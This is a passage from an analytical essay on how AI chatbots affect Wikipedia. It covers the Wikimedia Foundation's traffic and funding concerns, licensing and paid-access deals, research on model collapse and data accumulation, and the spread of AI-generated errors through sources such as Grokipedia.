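A chatbot could also skip encyclopedias and go straight to the news reports and research that Wikipedia cites. It would then have to choose between sources and work out what to say when they conflict, as Wikipedia's editors do. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) agrees with the Foundation that AI cannot check or debate facts, and adds that it cannot find objects in archives or photograph poorly documented places. The point about checking is out of date, since AI agents can now open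 a page and compare it with a claim, but they still need people to photograph those places.

### Readers, editors and donors

The Foundation's argument about the future rests on what it calls a "virtuous cycle". Readers visit Wikipedia, often from a search engine, and see that they can edit the page or give money, and a few do. The new editors improve the articles, and the donations pay for the servers. Search engines and AI companies then reuse the better articles and, if they link back, send more readers. The Foundation fears that chatbots will break the cycle, because readers who get their answer from a chatbot never see the edit button or the appeal for donations.

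Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) write in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* that Google was central to this cycle for most of Wikipedia's history, and that by 2008 it was sending the site most of its traffic. Google also gave the Foundation more than $10 million before it became a paying customer. But the two had never agreed on terms, and in 2012 Google began showing facts from Wikipedia directly in its search results. Tarkowski and Valdelli, who wrote the paper for the Swiss chapter, acknowledge that nobody has precisely measured how much Wikipedia gained from the arrangement.

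In October 2025, the Foundation reported that human page views from March to August that year were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The fall appeared only after the Foundation improved its bot detection and reclassified the 2025 traffic, because many bots had been counted as people. If similar bots went undetected in 2024, the real fall was smaller.

The figure also cannot show why people stopped visiting. Newer data link the decline to search. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that search engines' share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48% to 36% between 2022 and 2025, and that a 22% drop in visits from Google accounts for nearly all of the overall decline. Google's AI summaries could have caused this by keeping readers on Google's own pages, but so could people searching less and watching more video. Some of the loss may have begun before AI summaries. UTS (2025) cites an estimate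 by the analytics company Similarweb that visitors to Wikipedia fell by 23% in the three years to March 2025.

Fewer page views don't necessarily mean fewer editors, because most readers never edit. *The Death of Wikipedia*, a study from King's College London, compared twelve language editions before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no fall in views, visitors, edits or numbers of editors, though growth was slower in languages where ChatGPT was available. A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, as summarized by Zhu, found that views and edits fell more for articles whose content ChatGPT could reproduce. These results can both be true, because an edition can hold steady overall while some of its articles lose readers and editors.

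The Foundation's finances for 2024–25 were "looking rosy", according to Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*. The same piece describes a threat to the supply of new Wikipedia articles that has little to do with traffic. In 2026, after the Foundation dismissed some of its staff, more than 1,000 editors signed a pledge of solidarity with the workers and their union, and many suggested a strike that would stop almost all editing by the most active contributors.

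Bots have made Wikipedia more expensive to run. They produced more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. TechSpot reported that the Foundation blames them for at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. This cost is the clearest harm in the Foundation's case because it does not depend on a forecast about readers or volunteers.

### Credit and payment

The credit the Foundation asks for is practical when a chatbot looks something up, because the system has a record of which page it used. Creative Commons, the organization behind the licence, recommends giving the title, author, source and licence, and says that most AI systems fall short of this. Giving credit is much harder when the model answers from its training, because training mixes material from Wikipedia with material from millions of other pages, and the model usually keeps no record of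 where a fact came from.

It is unclear whether Wikipedia's licence, CC BY-SA, requires AI companies to give credit when they train models on its text. The licence's conditions apply only to uses that copyright law would otherwise forbid, and courts are still deciding when training is such a use. *Commons Captured* (2026) reports that in April 2024, Foundation executives acknowledged that even most of their paying customers were "not compliant with the letter of the Creative Commons rules".

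Those customers pay Wikimedia Enterprise for convenience, since anyone can still download the text free. Google signed up in 2022. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* explains that, of the companies in Enterprise's January 2026 announcement, Amazon and Meta were already customers and Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined within the past year. The Foundation also named three smaller companies, Ecosia, Pleias and ProRata, but did not list xAI.

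### Objections to the Foundation's case

Wikipedia's contributors agreed to a licence that allows commercial use. Edwards (2026), in *Wikipedia signs AI training deals with Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon*, writes that the companies had previously scraped Wikipedia "without permission", but the licence gives permission in advance to anyone who follows its terms. Molly White, a writer and longtime Wikipedia editor, accepts that the licence allows this use. In *Wait, not like that*, White argues that the real threat is that AI companies will kill the projects that make knowledge free. This is a better argument than one based on ownership, because it gives companies a reason to pay for the load their bots create even though they owe nothing for the text.

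Techdirt argues that AI companies should pay out of self-interest, because they need fresh, high-quality material. But each company benefits from Wikipedia whether or not it contributes, so it may prefer to let its competitors pay. Faster access gives companies a reason to subscribe even if they aren't concerned about Wikipedia's future.

The companies' past use of Wikipedia also does not prove that they will need it later. LLMpedia's models wrote about hundreds of thousands of subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, and ChatGPT has cited one of Wikipedia's competitors. The Foundation's best reply is that models need newer text, or a way to look it up, to cover new events. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse on material from after their training data ended, and that further training on the task did not make up for it. The newer text need not come from Wikipedia. The case for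 using Wikipedia is that its volunteers have already compared the sources and published the result for anyone to use.

The Foundation also gains from persuading people that AI depends on Wikipedia, because the argument helps it sell Enterprise subscriptions and raise donations. This is a good reason to ask for the study behind its claim about accuracy. Its claim about server costs is easier to accept, because those costs follow from traffic that the Foundation can count.

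Wikimedia Enterprise has not closed anything off so far, though some supporters of open knowledge worry that paid access will turn a commons into a product. The entry on *Wikimedia Enterprise* in a catalogue of data licences calls it an "invite it in" model, which shapes how AI companies reuse the text rather than blocking them. Researchers can still build on free copies of openly licensed work, as they did for the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte training collection described in The Signpost (2025). Paid access would become a danger if the Foundation let the free downloads become slow, incomplete or out of date while giving paying customers something much better. Large companies could then afford a current copy of Wikipedia, but a university laboratory or a volunteer project might not.

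## Would AI models degrade without new human writing?

In its November 2025 post, the Foundation wrote that generative AI "cannot exist without continually updated human-created knowledge", and that "without it, AI systems will fall into model collapse". Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when successive models are each trained on the output of earlier ones. Reid (2026) quotes the Foundation's full sentence in *Wikipedia just banned AI-generated content, allowing only two interesting exceptions*.

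The Foundation was discussing AI and human knowledge well before Grokipedia. In July 2023, Deckelmann asked in *Wikipedia's value in the age of generative AI* (2023) whether a system that could write everything in Wikipedia on its own would be the same as Wikipedia. Researchers had coined the term "model collapse" two months earlier, and commentators soon applied the idea to Wikipedia. That September, the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2023) wrote that without human-generated training data, AI systems "will inevitably malfunction".

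A trained model does not get worse on its own, because its parameters stay the same until someone trains it again. So the warning is about future models, and whether it comes true depends on what developers train them on.

### How rare facts disappear

The best-known account of how models degrade is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which describes two stages. In early collapse, models lose the rare cases, or "tails", of the original data. In late collapse, their output barely resembles the original data and usually has much less variety.

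Several kinds of error add up. A limited sample misses some rare cases. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to measurements that have two peaks. Training may also fail to find the best fit the model is capable of.

Sampling error alone is enough to degrade models trained on other models' output. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 500 sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is about a 14% chance that none of them contains the fact. If that happens, a successor that copies the frequencies exactly will never produce the fact, and neither will any model after it. A fact that appears in one of every ten sentences will almost certainly survive that round, but it could be lost in a later one. Shumailov and colleagues show that if each sample has a fixed size, the chain eventually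 produces the same single case every time.

A bell curve loses its spread in a similar way. Maximum likelihood fits a new curve to measurements from the old one by choosing the curve that makes those measurements most probable. It measures distances from the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the fitted variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is slightly too small on average. With 100 measurements from a curve whose variance is 1, the expected fitted variance is 0.99. For n measurements, it is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, a standard result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026) recover as a special case in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*.

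If we now draw 100 new measurements from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit a new curve and repeat, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. About 90% of the variance is left after ten rounds and 37% after 100. With larger samples the loss is much slower, and 10,000 measurements per round would leave 99% after 100 rounds.

Correcting the bias does not prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved their result for estimates that are right on average, which keep the expected variance at 1. But the variance of any one chain rises and falls at random, and a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original. With probability 1, a chain's variance eventually shrinks to zero, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average at 1. The fitted mean also shifts at random, so the expected squared distance from the original data grows without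 limit.

These proofs assume that each model learns only from the output of the one before it. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) corrected the Nature paper's statement of this condition, which now sets the shares of original data and of the previous generation's data to zero.

### The experiment with Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then had the model write a continuation for every passage in the collection, trained the next model on these continuations, and repeated the process for several generations.

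One version of the experiment discarded the original articles after the first generation, and the later models became noticeably worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. In the other version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. That version also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained articles may not explain the whole difference.

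The later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as the theory predicts. They also produced some text that the first model would never have written, because errors had built up. When given a prompt about who designed medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled passage about revival architecture, and by the fifth generation the reply was about something translated into more than 100 languages.

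The researchers generated text with beam search, which may have made the narrowing worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and leaves out unusual ones. The model was also tiny by current standards. The experiment is good evidence that collapse can happen in a language model, but it provides little evidence of how fast it would happen in a leading one.

### Keeping the original data

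AI companies can keep their old training data when they build new models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training successive generations of models. One replaced the existing data with new synthetic data in each generation, and the other added the synthetic data to everything collected before, including the original data.

They worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from T real data points, each with d inputs and an outcome that includes random noise of variance σ². Its expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). The model then generates new outcomes for the same inputs, with new random noise, and the next model learns from those outcomes.

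If the new data replace the old, each generation adds as much error as the first one had, so after n generations the error is n times as large, as Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in generation i is only 1/i of the total. Its noise has 1/i of the effect on the fitted weights, so it adds only 1/i² of the first generation's squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.65 times that of the first generation.

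Having more data does not explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. In that case the error rises more slowly than under replacement, but still without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Add to the original data |
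|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The limit of 1.64 depends on simplifying assumptions. Every generation reuses the same inputs and adds a batch of the same size, with at least d + 2 data points. The inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the true relationship is linear, so the model is never too simple for the data. Written language does not meet these conditions, so 1.64 is not a forecast for chatbots.

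The experiments with neural networks mostly agreed with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The models' predictions got worse over the generations when synthetic stories replaced the old data, but stayed as good or improved when synthetic stories were added to the old data. A model that generates the shapes of molecules also held steady when data accumulated. With accumulated data, the error of a model that generates faces still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the model stopped producing details such as glasses.

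The same is true of the bell curve. Turgeman and Tirer prove that if all the measurements stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n times its original value, even if every later batch is synthetic. With n = 100, at least 98% of the variance remains after any number of rounds, compared with 37% after 100 rounds when each batch replaces the last.

### What researchers mean by collapse

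Some of the disagreement since then comes from differing definitions of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsing only if its error grows without limit. They found that other researchers use the term when output shrinks to one or a few types, when it becomes uniform, or when quirks of earlier models become stronger. By the first definition, the face model that stopped generating faces with glasses may not have collapsed, but a reader interested in rare facts would probably say it had.

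*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, uses the term in yet another sense. They proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, according to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026). That is a problem for a company that spends heavily on more data, but it is much milder than a series of models that ends up producing nonsense.

Rylan Schaeffer, a lead author on the 2024 accumulation paper, returned to the subject with other colleagues in 2025. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

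Research from 2026 more closely models how companies collect text from the web, where new human and AI writing are mixed and nobody can reliably separate them. In Turgeman and Tirer's setup, each new batch contains some real data and some output from the current model, and the next model is trained on both alike. If the real share stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the fitted curve eventually converges on the true one. The share can even shrink towards zero, if slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a real share that falls in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of rounds, is enough for convergence, but one that falls in proportion to 1/√t is not.

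However, "eventually" can mean a long time. The estimated mean improves at the best possible rate while less than half of each batch is synthetic, but progress slows sharply above half. In the long run, halving the average squared error takes about 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is synthetic, but only twice as much if all of it is real. Human writing is therefore still valuable in this model even when collapse is impossible.

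Turgeman and Tirer's result is more optimistic than some earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data is critical for keeping models stable. The difference matters for the Foundation because a small, steady supply of human text is much easier to maintain than a large share of everything on the web.

### Synthetic data that someone has checked

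The collapse experiments mostly fed a model's output back into training without filtering it for quality, while developers who use synthetic data on purpose usually select or check it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment used children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for an earlier project. Very small models trained on these stories can write simple, coherent English.

Checking works best when a computer can do it. A developer can give a model a programming problem, have it write many solutions, run them against a set of tests and reward the ones that pass. The tests add information the model lacked, namely which of its attempts were right. The same approach works for mathematics problems with known answers or proofs that software can check. Models have improved quickly this way, including at tasks they initially did badly, and no person had to write the solutions they learned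 from.

The choice of filter affects what a model learns. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), which studies collapse in programming models, describes earlier work in which researchers selected outputs with a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers). Repeated training then pushed the models towards whatever the reward model scored highly. If a filter scores confident writing above accurate writing, more rounds of training could make a model more convincing but no more accurate.

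This is a bigger problem for an encyclopedia than for mathematics. No test suite can establish who founded a small-town museum or when a singer's father died. AI agents can compare documents, but someone has to write those documents first. The checking that Wikipedia's volunteers do is hardest to replace for facts like these.

Developers could also try to keep unwanted AI text out of their training data. *Context Collapse* lists two methods. Models can add hidden watermarks to the text they generate, and developers can use detectors to give suspected AI text less weight in training. Watermarks help only if the companies that generate text use them, and Turgeman and Tirer describe reliable detection as an open problem.

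### Out of date, but not collapsed

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as forgetting that happens even if the world stays the same. Staleness is a different problem, in which a model can describe the past as accurately as before but be wrong about the present, because a mayor has lost an election or a company has changed its name since its training data ended.

When Grokipedia went months without updates in 2026, its articles became outdated but did not lose any rare facts or variety.

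Live search lets chatbots find pages written after their training ended. Wikidata, for example, is a free database of facts that more than 12,000 volunteers maintain and that Wikipedia also draws on. Wikimedia Deutschland argues that a system that consults Wikidata can give more current answers than one that relies only on its training. But search cannot find an event that nobody has recorded. The first record usually comes from a journalist, a researcher or a public office, and Wikipedia's volunteers then work from those reports.

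The Foundation's sentence describes models going out of date much better than it describes model collapse. The Foundation calls for knowledge that is "continually updated", but Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new real data after the first generation in their experiments, and keeping the original data was enough to prevent or greatly slow the decline. On this evidence, a company that kept today's human writing and added only synthetic text could keep building models that write well and correctly answer many questions about the world up to 2026, but their answers about later events would be unreliable.

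The word "will" is also too strong, because model collapse happens under particular conditions that developers can avoid. The Foundation could have more easily defended the claim that AI systems will go out of date without new human writing, since every developer needs a source of news.

### Errors that come back as sources

The third risk is contamination, which occurs when an AI model's mistake gets into a source that people or other models rely on. Wikimedia Deutschland describes a "spiral of distorted knowledge" in which false AI-generated text enters Wikipedia and then becomes training data for new models. This can happen even if developers keep all their old data and add new human writing every day.

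Small language editions of Wikipedia are especially vulnerable to AI-generated errors. The Greenlandic Wikipedia received more and more incorrect AI-assisted translations until its administrator asked the community to discuss the project's future, and it has since shut down. In a language with little other writing online, a few hundred bad articles could make up a noticeable share of a model's training data in that language.

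People often use "model collapse" to describe the spread of AI-generated text through human sources, as well as the degradation of models trained on such text. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia positions itself as a defence against AI slop* applies the term to the possibility that Wikipedia will draw on sources written by models trained on Wikipedia. *Technohybridism* (2026) places collapse in a closed technical loop of models and training data. It distinguishes this from an open social loop, in which people and institutions decide which machine-written text survives, and the text can do harm without any model being retrained. For example, a chatbot might find a false date on a website and repeat it to a student.

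Grokipedia became a source for chatbots within three months of its launch. The Guardian found ChatGPT citing it in tests, and the search analytics company Ahrefs found it cited in more than 263,000 of 13.6 million ChatGPT responses, or about 2%. Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or about 21%. The Verge reported in the same month that Google's Gemini and AI search features, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity also used Grokipedia, mostly for obscure or very specific questions. Readers are least likely to notice mistakes in answers to such questions.

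These figures count citations rather than errors, and many of the cited passages may have been correct. They may also overstate Grokipedia's later reach. In early February 2026, search analysts reported that the site had become much less visible in Google's results and AI answers. The site's traffic later recovered, then dropped sharply again between August and September.

English Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia as a source, which means that, with narrow exceptions, nobody should cite it in an article. They did so because its claims are hard to verify, it contains copyrighted material, and citing it could be circular. Because xAI adapted many Grokipedia articles from Wikipedia, an unsupported sentence could pass from Wikipedia to Grokipedia and return with what looked like an independent reference. The ban on AI-generated text has a similar purpose. Reid connects it with the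 Foundation's warning about collapse, but the editors' stated reason was that such text often breaks Wikipedia's core content policies.

Deprecation works only for direct citations on Wikipedia. A reporter might ask a chatbot about a little-known person, get a false detail that came from Grokipedia, and print it. Wikipedia's editors could then cite the news article without knowing where the detail came from.
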